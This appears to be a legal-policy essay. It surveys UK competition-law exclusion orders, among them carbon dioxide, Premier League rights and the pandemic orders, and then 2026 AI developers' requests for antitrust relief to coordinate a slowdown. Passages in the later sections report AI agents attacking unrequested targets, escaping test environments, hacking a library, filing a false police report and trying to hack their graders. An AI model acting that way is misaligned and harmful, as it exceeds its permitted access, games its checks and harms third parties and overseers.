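The groceries and dairy orders had banned any sharing of prices. This order allowed it for 13 days because CF would stop producing unless its customers paid more. Ministers can evidently permit competitors to discuss prices when the purpose requires it, but here they limited that permission to a short period and one subject. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy did not explain why CF could not have negotiated with each distributor separately.

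The companies finished their price talks eight days before the order existed, relying on the government's 1 October announcement that it intended to make one. According to the official publisher's entry for *The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021*, the government laid the order before Parliament on 21 October and brought it into force on 15 November. Because the order was backdated, the government did not need to hurry and could observe the 21-day convention, but the deal was already in operation when the order reached Parliament.

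The companies had to notify their agreements, as under the pandemic orders. Air Liquide's *Notification to the Department for Business Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2021) covers its agreement with CF and is dated 29 November, two weeks after the order came into force.

The department said a carbon dioxide shortage would affect animal welfare, food processing, the nuclear industry and healthcare, and warned of shortages for critical national infrastructure. These reasons are plainly compelling, but it is less obvious that the situation was exceptional. Fuel prices had risen quickly, but Britain's dependence on a few carbon dioxide plants was well known, and ministers had not made an exclusion order during a serious shortage in the summer of 2018.

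The order also moved the cost from taxpayers, who had been covering CF's losses before the deal, to the distributors, who could try to pass it on to abattoirs and drinks companies. George Eustice, the environment secretary, had warned in September that the price of carbon dioxide could rise from £200 to £1,000 a tonne. The department consulted the companies that would benefit from the order about its scope, but held no formal consultation in which buyers further down the chain could have objected. An exclusion order costs the Treasury nothing, which gives ministers a reason to prefer it to a subsidy even when a subsidy would be fairer.

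CF and the distributors later agreed a second deal, again at a price that would keep CF producing (NFU, *New industry deal on carbon dioxide supplies*). The order had protected price talks only until 12 October 2021, so the companies must have negotiated this deal under ordinary competition law. This suggests that either the first talks needed less protection than people assumed, or the exclusion had achieved its purpose by giving the companies time.

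### Football: an order to keep a price from falling

The Premier League's twenty clubs are competitors, but they sell the television rights to their matches jointly. The European Commission investigated this, and in 2006 the league promised to divide the rights into packages, auction them every three years and never sell every package to the same company. Those promises expired in 2013, but the league kept holding auctions voluntarily. The auctions were the main competitive check on the joint sale.

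The next auction was due in early 2021. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights)* (2021), the pandemic had cost the league and its clubs about £1 billion in the 2019/20 season and had lowered the value of football rights across Europe. The league asked the government to let it renew its existing deals with Sky, BT, Amazon and the BBC for three years without an auction. Press reports valued the deals at about £5 billion. In *UK Government looking to exempt Premier League broadcasting deal from competition law*, the law firm CMS thought an auction would probably bring in less.

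#### What the league offered in return

The league promised to maintain its payments to the rest of English and Welsh football, worth more than £1.5 billion over three years, and to add at least £100 million. Huddleston (2021), the sports minister, told two committees of MPs that the league would split the new money roughly equally among the National League (just below the four main professional divisions), women's football, clubs in the third and fourth divisions, grassroots football, and initiatives across the game. The league would also keep up its payments if its overseas television income fell, and increase them if that income rose.

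This was less generous than it sounds, because the league was already paying most of the £1.5 billion, and the total included "parachute payments" to clubs recently relegated from the Premier League. The guaranteed new money came to about a fiftieth of what the broadcasters were paying.

Paul Scully made *The Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021*, statutory instrument 2021/1148, on 14 October 2021. The order lifted both prohibitions, named the four broadcasters and the five existing agreements, and protected renewals only on "the same or substantially the same terms". It applied retrospectively from 13 May, when the government announced it was minded to make the order, and expired in June 2025, 14 days after the last match of the 2024/25 season.

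The order does not mention the promised payments. The government recorded them in a separate memorandum of understanding, according to the law firm Wiggin. Paragraph 7(2) would have allowed Scully to make the deals' protection conditional on the payments, but he did not do so. If the league had stopped paying, its broadcasting deals would have remained protected until a minister revoked the order.

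#### Exceptional and compelling reasons for football

Several of the government's reasons would have applied equally in any other year. Ministers argued that clubs are central to their communities, that the system of promotion and relegation is valuable in itself, and that the Premier League earns export income and improves Britain's reputation abroad. If those reasons were enough, the league could have a permanent exclusion. The only exceptional circumstance was the pandemic, because clubs at every level had lost income and the auction fell before they had recovered.

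To show that the case was compelling, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy pointed to "a real prospect that some clubs and facilities could cease to exist". It did not estimate how many, or how far the price of the rights might fall. The obvious alternative was for the Premier League, which was much richer than the clubs it was offering to help, to hold the auction and pay them the same amount out of lower receipts. The department did not explain why the league could not do this.

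The renewals may have been lawful without the order. The department wanted to give the parties "maximum legal certainty", so it protected them against some claims without being sure that anyone would bring them or that they would succeed. Past investigations had looked only at joint selling by the clubs, but Scully's order also covered claims that the renewals shut out other broadcasters or amounted to an abuse of dominance. Paragraph 7 requires reasons why the prohibition ought not to apply, and removing a remote legal risk is a weak one.

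#### What critics said

The government received 15 responses after its announcement in May. Most were supportive, and three raised substantive concerns or questions:

- One respondent objected to renewing the "near live" package, which covers delayed broadcasts and online clips. Huddleston replied that splitting up the packages could disrupt the arrangements, and that nobody had indicated that they might bid for this one.
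- Another warned that consumers might pay more without an auction. Huddleston thought the risk low and outweighed by the benefits to football.
- A third asked about the "fair dealing" exception in copyright law, which Huddleston confirmed would not change.

The government's answer on prices was weak because it gave two inconsistent explanations. Huddleston expected broadcasters to hold subscription prices steady because they were renewing the rights on existing terms. Two months later, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy argued that there was no causal link between what broadcasters pay for the rights and what viewers pay for a subscription. If so, the renewal could hardly keep subscription prices steady.

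The department also accepted that the broadcasters might pay more than they would have bid at an auction, but treated this as their voluntary decision. They had good reason to pay more, since a renewal protected them for three years from anyone who might have outbid them. Officials found no evidence that an auction would have brought in a new broadcaster, which is the best answer to the critics. But an auction can lower the price even if no newcomer wins, because the existing bidders can offer less.

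#### A precedent with limits

The football order is the hardest to defend on the Act's wording, because its purpose was to keep a price higher than it might have been in the market. The public benefit depended on a wealthy seller passing on some of the proceeds. An opponent could have argued that the real aim was to protect the league's income, and that this is not what paragraph 7 is for.

The government would have had a reasonable defence to a legal challenge. It had announced its plan five months in advance, invited responses, answered them and limited the exclusion to existing deals for three seasons. A court would also have been slow to overrule a minister's view of football's value to the country. The order shows what a minister was willing to sign, but nobody appears to have challenged it, so it remains unclear whether a court would have upheld it.

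Supporters of an AI order could fairly ask why a possible catastrophe should count for less than the finances of lower-league clubs. That comparison supports the importance of their aim, but the football order is too weak a model for showing that companies need an exclusion to achieve it.

### Orders made since 2021

In the autumn of 2021, ministers seemed to be getting used to issuing exclusion orders. Simmons & Simmons asked whether the orders were becoming a "new crutch" for the government. K&L Gates warned that using them regularly in response to economic shocks would create uncertainty for businesses and could weaken the competition regime.

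Both firms also considered whether ministers might use the power for climate change, which is closer to AI risk than a petrol shortage is because the harm builds up over decades. They were sceptical because they saw an exclusion order as a short-term measure, and they thought it would be better to change the ordinary rules so that companies could cooperate on sustainability within a settled framework. Simmons & Simmons reported that a member of the Competition Appeal Tribunal found it ironic that ministers could suspend competition law to keep fossil fuels flowing while companies struggled to cooperate on using less of them.

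Since 2021, ministers appear to have made only one exclusion order, in February 2022, for health services in England. They did not make another for carbon dioxide, or make one in response to the surge in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine that month. On climate change, the UK took roughly the approach that the two firms had preferred. The CMA published guidance on environmental agreements in 2023, and ministers did not use paragraph 7.

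## What the orders have in common

Ministers appear to have made thirteen exclusion orders, the first for surface warships in 2006. The later orders cover subjects as different as guided missiles and televised football, but their terms are similar enough to compare.

| Order | Reason or purpose | Who could take part | What they could do | What stayed forbidden | Trigger and length | Backdated to | Notification | Chapter II lifted |
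|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 2007 | National security; keeping skills | Companies the minister designated, and their partners | Make any agreement about guided weapons | Restrictions in other markets | No trigger or end date; revoked December 2011 | No | No | Yes |
| Submarines, 2008 | National security | Companies the minister designated | Agree on building and maintaining submarines; buy jointly | Restrictions beyond that work | No trigger or end date | No | No | No |
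| Fuel, 2012 | Disruption to fuel supply | The minister and companies in a joint protocol | Plan and carry out emergency distribution | Restrictions in markets for unaffected fuel | Minister declares a disruption; no end date | No | No | No |
| Groceries, March 2020 | Shortages from COVID-19 | Retailers and suppliers; logistics firms | Limit purchases, share stock data, coordinate ranges and opening hours | Sharing costs or prices | 28 March to 8 October 2020 | 1 March 2020 | Within 14 days | No |
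| Health, England and Wales, 2020 | Helping the NHS with COVID-19 | NHS bodies and private providers | Share staff and facilities, buy jointly, divide up services | Private providers sharing costs or prices | Spring 2020 to 29 July 2021 | 1 March 2020 | Within 14 days | No |
| Solent ferries, 2020 | Keeping crossings running | Named ferry companies | Coordinate timetables and routes; share staff | Sharing costs or prices | 28 March 2020 to 29 July 2021 | 16 March 2020 | Within 14 days | No |
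| Dairy, 2020 | Surplus milk | Farmers, processors and traders; logistics firms | Share capacity; cut milk production temporarily | Sharing costs or prices; cuts meant to drive out a supplier | 2 May to 1 August 2020 | 1 April 2020 | Within 14 days | No |
| Groceries, December 2020 | Feared shortages | Retailers and suppliers | As in March, plus sharing data on ports | Sharing costs or prices | 11 January to 31 March 2021 | 17 December 2020 | Within 14 days | No |
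| Football, 2021 | Protecting the game's finances | The Premier League, its clubs and four broadcasters | Renew five deals without an auction | Substantially different terms | 7 November 2021 to June 2025 | 13 May 2021 | No | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide, 2021 | Keeping a plant open | One producer and three distributors | Discuss purchase prices for 13 days; share out supplies | Distributors sharing prices while sharing out supplies | 15 November 2021 to 31 January 2022 | 30 September 2021 | Within 14 days | No |
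| Health, England, 2022 | Helping the NHS with COVID-19 | As in 2020 | As in 2020 | As in 2020 | 9 to 31 March 2022 | 7 December 2021 | Within 14 days | No |

### The usual form and the exceptions

Eight of the nine orders made since 2020 state the purpose that an agreement must serve, list the activities it may cover, and protect it only if the companies notify the minister in time. Each of the eight also covers some agreements made before the order came into force.

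The defence and fuel orders are older and looser, and rely mainly on the government's involvement. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008*, which covers nuclear submarines, let a company take part only if it had relevant skills, such as building submarines or removing their reactors, and a contract in which the minister designated it as a participant. Participants could then make agreements with each other about that work. The order protected outside suppliers only when they sold to participants who were buying jointly, whereas the weapons order protected a wider range of agreements with outsiders.

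The football order fits neither pattern. It sets no purpose that the renewals must serve, and the government was not a party to them. Its main safeguard is that it identifies each of the five deals by date, parties and package of matches. That left little to notify, but it also prevented anyone from using the order for anything else.

Every order except the football one confines the restriction to the market or activity it names. None of the twelve made protection depend on approval by the CMA or another independent body. The groceries, health and dairy orders let rivals limit what they supplied, but no minister has yet written an order to let companies delay a better product.

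### Six working tests for a new order

A minister considering a new order could work through six tests, only some of which are law:

1. The government can name a serious public harm and point to evidence of it. **Required by the Act**, which asks for exceptional and compelling reasons, though publishing the evidence is practice.
2. Competition law is really standing in the way of preventing that harm. **Required by the Act.**
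3. The order describes the agreements it protects and contains a closed list of permitted activities. **Partly required by the Act**, which asks for a particular agreement or a description. The closed list is practice.
4. Companies may not share information about costs or prices. **Practice only.**
5. The order ends on a set date, or applies only after a defined event. **Practice only.**
6. The state can see what the companies have agreed. **Practice only.**

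An order that failed one of the practice tests would not be unlawful for that reason alone. But the trade agreement with the EU requires such orders to be proportionate, and that would be harder to show for an order with no end date or closed list.

**Evidence of harm.** The orders contain no evidence, so the reasoning is in other documents. Those documents were fuller when ministers acted without an emergency. The government prepared impact assessments for the weapons, submarine and fuel orders, but none for the pandemic orders, which was understandable in March 2020. It also did without a full assessment for the football order because it foresaw "no, or no significant, impact" on the private, voluntary or public sector, which is surprising given how valuable the broadcasting deals were. A minister acting before a disaster would have time to prepare a full assessment.

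**Competition law as the obstacle.** Ministers have applied this test most loosely. Addleshaw Goddard's *A summary of the government's response to date* (2020) describes the pandemic orders as allowing cooperation that "may not otherwise have been permissible". The word "may" is accurate, because in several cases nobody established that the cooperation was unlawful. Legal doubt can still be an obstacle if it stops companies from doing something urgent, as it did with Dairy UK's survey of spare capacity. The football order is a much weaker case, because the league could have held its auction.

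Each order contains a closed list, so companies can see where their protection ends. St John's Chambers pointed out that the Chapter I prohibition continued to apply to anything the pandemic orders did not cover.

The orders usually ban discussion of prices, though the carbon dioxide order made an exception. The usual ban still allows companies to share other sensitive information. Latham & Watkins' *CMA Publishes Register of Competition Law Exclusion Orders Relating to COVID-19* (2020) notes that private health providers could share potentially commercially sensitive information, such as details of their capacity. A company that knows its rival is at full capacity can raise its own prices without being told what the rival charges.

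**The orders have an end date or trigger.** The pandemic orders show why this provision needs careful drafting. In the dispute over ending exclusions by notice, Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments took the position that Parliament must give a minister this kind of discretion expressly or, exceptionally, by necessary implication. The government then corrected four orders. According to the official publisher's entry for the *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order 2020*, that instrument was made because of "defects" in the four orders.

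A fixed end date avoids the problem because the exclusion ends without another decision. The government nevertheless revoked the December groceries order after it had expired, "for completeness". The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Thirteenth Report of Session 2021–22* (2021) criticised this for confusing "an already complicated statute book", and the department apologised.

The state can see what companies have agreed if they notify it of their agreements or if it is a party to them. Notification is easier to arrange, but being a party gives the state a better view, though it may not give the public one.

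### The CMA's promise not to act

Ministers made orders for only four sectors in 2020: groceries, health, ferries and dairy. Companies in other sectors had only an assurance from the regulator, the CMA, which said on 19 March that it had no intention of acting against cooperation or rationing that was necessary to protect consumers.

Guidance from the CMA (2020) followed on 25 March and set five conditions. Cooperation had to be:

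- appropriate and necessary to avoid a shortage or secure supply;
- clearly in the public interest;
- of benefit to consumers;
- a response to critical issues caused by the pandemic;
- no longer than those issues required.

The CMA also explained how it would apply the section 9 exemption during the pandemic. Making essential goods available would count as an improvement in production or distribution, and avoiding a significant shortage would probably give consumers a fair share of the benefit. To decide whether a restriction was indispensable, it would mainly ask whether companies could reasonably consider the cooperation necessary "in the circumstances and limited time available". That was generous, because a company acting in a hurry would not have to prove it had found the least restrictive solution. On the last condition, the CMA wanted competition to survive wherever possible, so companies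 that had to share information about capacity might still compete on price.

In some respects the guidance was stricter than the orders. The CMA warned retailers not to exclude smaller rivals from joint efforts, but the groceries order contained no such rule. The CMA also said it would not tolerate businesses colluding to keep prices artificially high when demand fell. That warning could have worried dairy companies that wanted to agree production cuts, even if their aim was to avoid dumping milk, so an order was more useful to them than the CMA's promise.

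The CMA could make its promise quickly, without legislation, and apply it to every industry at once. It did not ask companies to notify it, and it was willing to give informal advice on critical cases if it had the staff. But the promise left the Chapter I prohibition in force, so private claims remained possible and a court could still hold an agreement void. The CMA said that courts might take its guidance into account, but they did not have to follow it.

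An exclusion order avoided those problems but was narrow. Supermarkets that went beyond the listed activities, or notified too late, could rely only on the CMA's promise. Neither method gave complete immunity, and the law firm Freeths (2020) warned its clients that there was "no 'free pass'" during the crisis. The CMA's promise also could not bind the European Commission, which could still apply EU competition law in the UK until the end of 2020.

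### What lawyers and economists have made of crisis exclusions

Europe's competition authorities took roughly the view that ordinary competition law could accommodate most of the cooperation that a crisis requires. In a joint statement on 23 March 2020, which the CMA quoted in its guidance, they said that necessary, temporary measures to avoid shortages were "unlikely to be problematic", because they would either not restrict competition or bring benefits that most likely outweighed the restriction. If that view is right, few of the orders were legally necessary.

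Two events give this view some support. The regulator had exempted the oil companies' emergency pact under section 9 long before there was a fuel order, and the carbon dioxide companies reached their second deal after the protection for price talks had ended. The argument is strongest for sharing information about stocks or spare capacity, and weaker for the hospitals' agreement to make some paying patients wait and for the permission to cut milk production.

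The case for the orders is that they gave businesses legal certainty. BEIS said it brought the dairy order into force quickly to give businesses "the certainty that they can immediately undertake activities" needed in response to the pandemic. Because the possible fines are large, a company may hesitate even when its lawyers think it will probably win, and a few weeks' delay during a food shortage could do real harm.

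This is a good argument for an order when cooperation is urgent and the companies would otherwise hold back. It is weaker when they have already gone ahead or when waiting would do the public little harm. The orders also provided less certainty than one would expect from this argument. Companies still had to judge whether an agreement had the right purpose and restricted competition only in the permitted ways, and a court could later disagree. Giving companies this certainty also meant that customers harmed by an excluded agreement lost their right to damages.

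Economists have mostly worried about how coordination affects prices and whether it outlasts the crisis. In 2020 the competition scholars Peter Ormosi and Andreas Stephan warned of the dangers of letting rivals coordinate more closely during the pandemic. The best-known historical evidence comes from the United States, where the National Industrial Recovery Act let industries agree codes of conduct free from antitrust law from 1933 to 1935, in the hope of ending the Depression. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that this policy and the accompanying labour policies kept prices and wages too high, and explained about 60% of the weakness of the recovery. Other economists disagree, notably Gauti Eggertsson, who argued that higher prices helped because the economy was in deflation.

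The American scheme was far broader than any UK order. It covered much of the economy and was meant to raise prices, so it is poor evidence that a three-month agreement about surplus milk would do lasting damage. It does support the usual ban on sharing prices, and it counts against the reasoning behind the football order, which also treated a falling price as the harm to prevent.

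## What AI developers asked for in 2026

Ministers do not appear to have made an exclusion order for AI. In 2026, however, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly said the industry should slow down, and some companies asked the US government for relief from antitrust (competition) law. Those requests are the best guide to what a UK order would have to cover.

### An essay in June and a statement in July

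In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point but found the pace of progress alarming. The essay ended by calling for a slowdown and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verifiable pause. Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

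A pause in training would be legally difficult to verify. A company that stopped training would want proof that its rivals had stopped too, and that proof might include their use of computing power and their training plans, which competitors are not normally allowed to share. A pause without verification would avoid this problem, but each company would have little reason to trust that the others had stopped.

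In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), a lawsuit later quoted them as acknowledging that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The lawsuit also alleges that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

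The pressure the executives described is commercial, and lifting the Chapter I prohibition would not remove it. An exclusion order could help only by letting the companies promise each other that they would all slow down.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. First, progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

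The incident is evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, and a minister considering an exclusion order would need evidence of this kind. According to the essay, the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The forecast of much greater damage is Amodei's own judgement.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
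2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

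Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

This waiver is narrower than the plan it was meant to support, because it covers talking about safety but not agreeing on the limits Amodei wanted. A UK order that covered only "safety conversations" would likewise not protect a cap on training that came out of them.

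Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible reason to want an agreement, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers. But it would worry a competition lawyer because it comes close to the legal definition of a concerted practice, in which rivals replace the risks of competition with cooperation.

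### The replies from rival companies

The other companies' leaders responded the same day. According to the lawsuit, as Levine summarises it, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

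Altman disagreed with Amodei about the waiver. He wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this reply to 14 September. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

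The two chief executives may have had different activities in mind. Existing law probably allows companies to do a good deal of joint safety work, such as commissioning a shared test, but a joint limit on progress carries much greater legal risk. However, Altman blurred the distinction by also saying that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the United States, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their only claim is under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American ban on anti-competitive agreements. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are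 restricting output and quality. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven loss).

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what the executives said in public. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and the replies were acceptances, so the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses, according to Stan, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

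The plaintiffs in the case against the companies argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency made the companies coordinate.

The CMA can fine a business only if it broke the ban intentionally or negligently. An AI developer that asked a UK minister for an exclusion order, failed to get one and went ahead anyway would struggle to argue that it had not realised its conduct might break the ban. The carbon dioxide companies also went ahead before they had an order, but the government had announced that it intended to make one.

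The first of the plaintiffs' two difficulties is proving an agreement. In the replies Levine quotes, no executive specifies how much slower a company would go or for how long, so the defendants can argue that they shared an opinion but each made its own decisions. The alleged working group may matter more than the public statements if it discussed particular models or dates.

The second is proving a loss. Subscription prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", in which customers pay the same each month for worse models than competition would have produced. They concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared, because the alleged agreement dates from September and development takes months. But they say the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and when they release models.

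A British subscriber who sued in the Competition Appeal Tribunal would have the same difficulty proving loss and less to gain, because UK courts do not triple damages.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They give up little by conceding this, because American law generally protects joint lobbying of the government. They object to private companies deciding the pace of AI among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could kill everyone.

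By 3 October the court had not certified a class and the defendants had not responded to the complaint. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### The response in Washington

Senators had been working on an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei published the September essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential and members often use to carry other measures. The senators were Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, whose own bill dealt with sharing information about threats. The exemption was not law when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

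Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", accusing the companies of using safety to keep competitors out.

The accusation is stronger against some proposals than others. If the leading developers only slowed down, companies outside the agreement would have a chance to catch up. The leaders would be harder to challenge if they also wrote safety standards that newcomers could not afford to meet. Even a slowdown without such standards might suit the company that was ahead, if it stopped the other leading developers from overtaking.

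Other critics also distrusted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race was dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but thought AI companies could hold safety talks if the talks were properly structured.

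In November, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers many unlawful or unfair business practices besides anti-competitive agreements. The defendants include all four companies sued in *Buist* for allegedly agreeing to slow down, but this lawsuit is about the dangers of what they have built. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that escaped from OpenAI and hacked an online platform, which OpenAI did not discover until days later. It also cites an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

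In November, Amodei put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, the outside checkers from the September plan. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace frontier progress more generally. Amodei called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He also described the September plan differently. It had originally called for companies to coordinate on standards and limits, but now democratic governments and industry would "work together to govern the pace of AI".

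This is a significant change for competition law because companies that each obey a statutory speed limit have not agreed anything with one another, so they would have much less need of a waiver. The White House had also shifted its position slightly by then. Amodei wrote that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, although evaluators inside each company do not require rivals to coordinate. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

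### Sharing, standards and slowing down

The word "pacing" has come to cover three different requests, and competition law treats them differently.

Some developers want to **share safety information**. One company might warn another that a certain training method had produced agents that tried to hack the system grading them. Each company would still decide for itself how to respond. Banks and Schiff's bill falls into this category, as does Amodei's waiver if "safety conversations" means discussions of technical risks. The main danger to competition is that a warning might also reveal a company's unreleased models or launch dates to a rival.

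**Joint standards** go further, because the companies agree on how they should all behave. Amodei proposed common safety standards, and Hassabis proposed a body to set them. Under the CMA's guidance, an agreement on standards will normally be lawful if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply and the standard is available on fair terms. A shared method for testing whether a model helps people to make biological weapons could meet those conditions. A rule requiring every company to give evaluators two months with a model before releasing it would probably fail them, because it would work only if companies had to comply. It would also delay every participant's products.

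**Slowing down** means rivals accept a limit on progress, such as a cap on the computing power used for training or a minimum gap between releases. Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" fall into this category, as does the broad exemption companies sought in Washington. Developers would most need an exclusion order for these agreements, because section 2 of the Competition Act expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development.

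A minister would do better to consider these requests separately, because evidence that justifies one may not justify another. Combining them lets supporters of a slowdown present it as an extension of harmless safety talks, and lets opponents treat a warning about a dangerous flaw as the start of a cartel.

### What the requests mean for the UK

All of these requests concerned US law. Amodei asked the US government for a waiver, senators drafted a US exemption, and companies lobbied Congress and federal regulators. Even if every request had succeeded, the Chapter I prohibition would still have applied to an agreement that might affect trade in the UK, where these developers sell their models and Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

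Developers could already ask the CMA for informal guidance on joint safety work, but the CMA cannot lift the ban on anticompetitive agreements. Developers would need to approach a minister about a slowdown agreement.

The minister would have to be satisfied that competition law was hindering coordination, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amodei's essay and the *Buist* case support the companies because they show that the legal risk is real. But Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the three companies had been working together for weeks without one. A developer can also act alone in some circumstances. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. Before making an order, the minister could reasonably ask OpenAI which safety measures it had put off because of competition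 law.

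## Draft order one: sharing safety information

Sharing safety information is the easiest of the developers' 2026 requests to justify, and they already share some. A minister's main difficulty would be showing that the developers needed an exclusion order to share more.

### What developers could share

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven ways for rival developers to cooperate on safety. One is an agreement to pause development, which is a slowdown agreement. The other six mostly involve sharing information or resources, and each could affect competition:

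| Cooperation | Example | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A developer tells rivals how its agents escaped a test environment | The warning may reveal an unreleased model |
| Methods and results | Developers exchange safety techniques and test scores | Scores may show how strong a rival's next model is |
| Testing one another's models | Each company runs its safety tests on the other's model | Testers may learn what an unreleased model can do and when it will launch |
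| Pooled resources | One company lends another computing power for safety tests | Companies may learn each other's capacity and costs |
| Joint development | Rivals build a model to use in tests | They may stop doing similar work separately |
| Standards | Companies agree how to test for dangerous capabilities | Smaller rivals may be unable to comply |

Felstead thinks most of this cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge under US law. But safety talks could lead to worse agreements. Two developers might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both could afford safety research. They might also divide the market, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work.

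Some dangerous capabilities are also selling points. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software could help criminals break into networks, but security companies would pay to use it. A developer that warned its rivals about such a model would also be telling them about a future product.

### What they share already

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), these are:

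- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving their own tests or fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

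The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. The Forum has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exchanges have improved safety. It plans to invite other frontier AI developers to take part and is exploring how to share information with governments.

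In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that the three companies hope to launch an industry body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. If the new body could stop a member from releasing a model, its rules would go well beyond sharing information.

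### Whether they need an order

Much of this sharing probably doesn't restrict competition. If a developer tells its rivals about a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, they learn nothing about its prices or launch plans.

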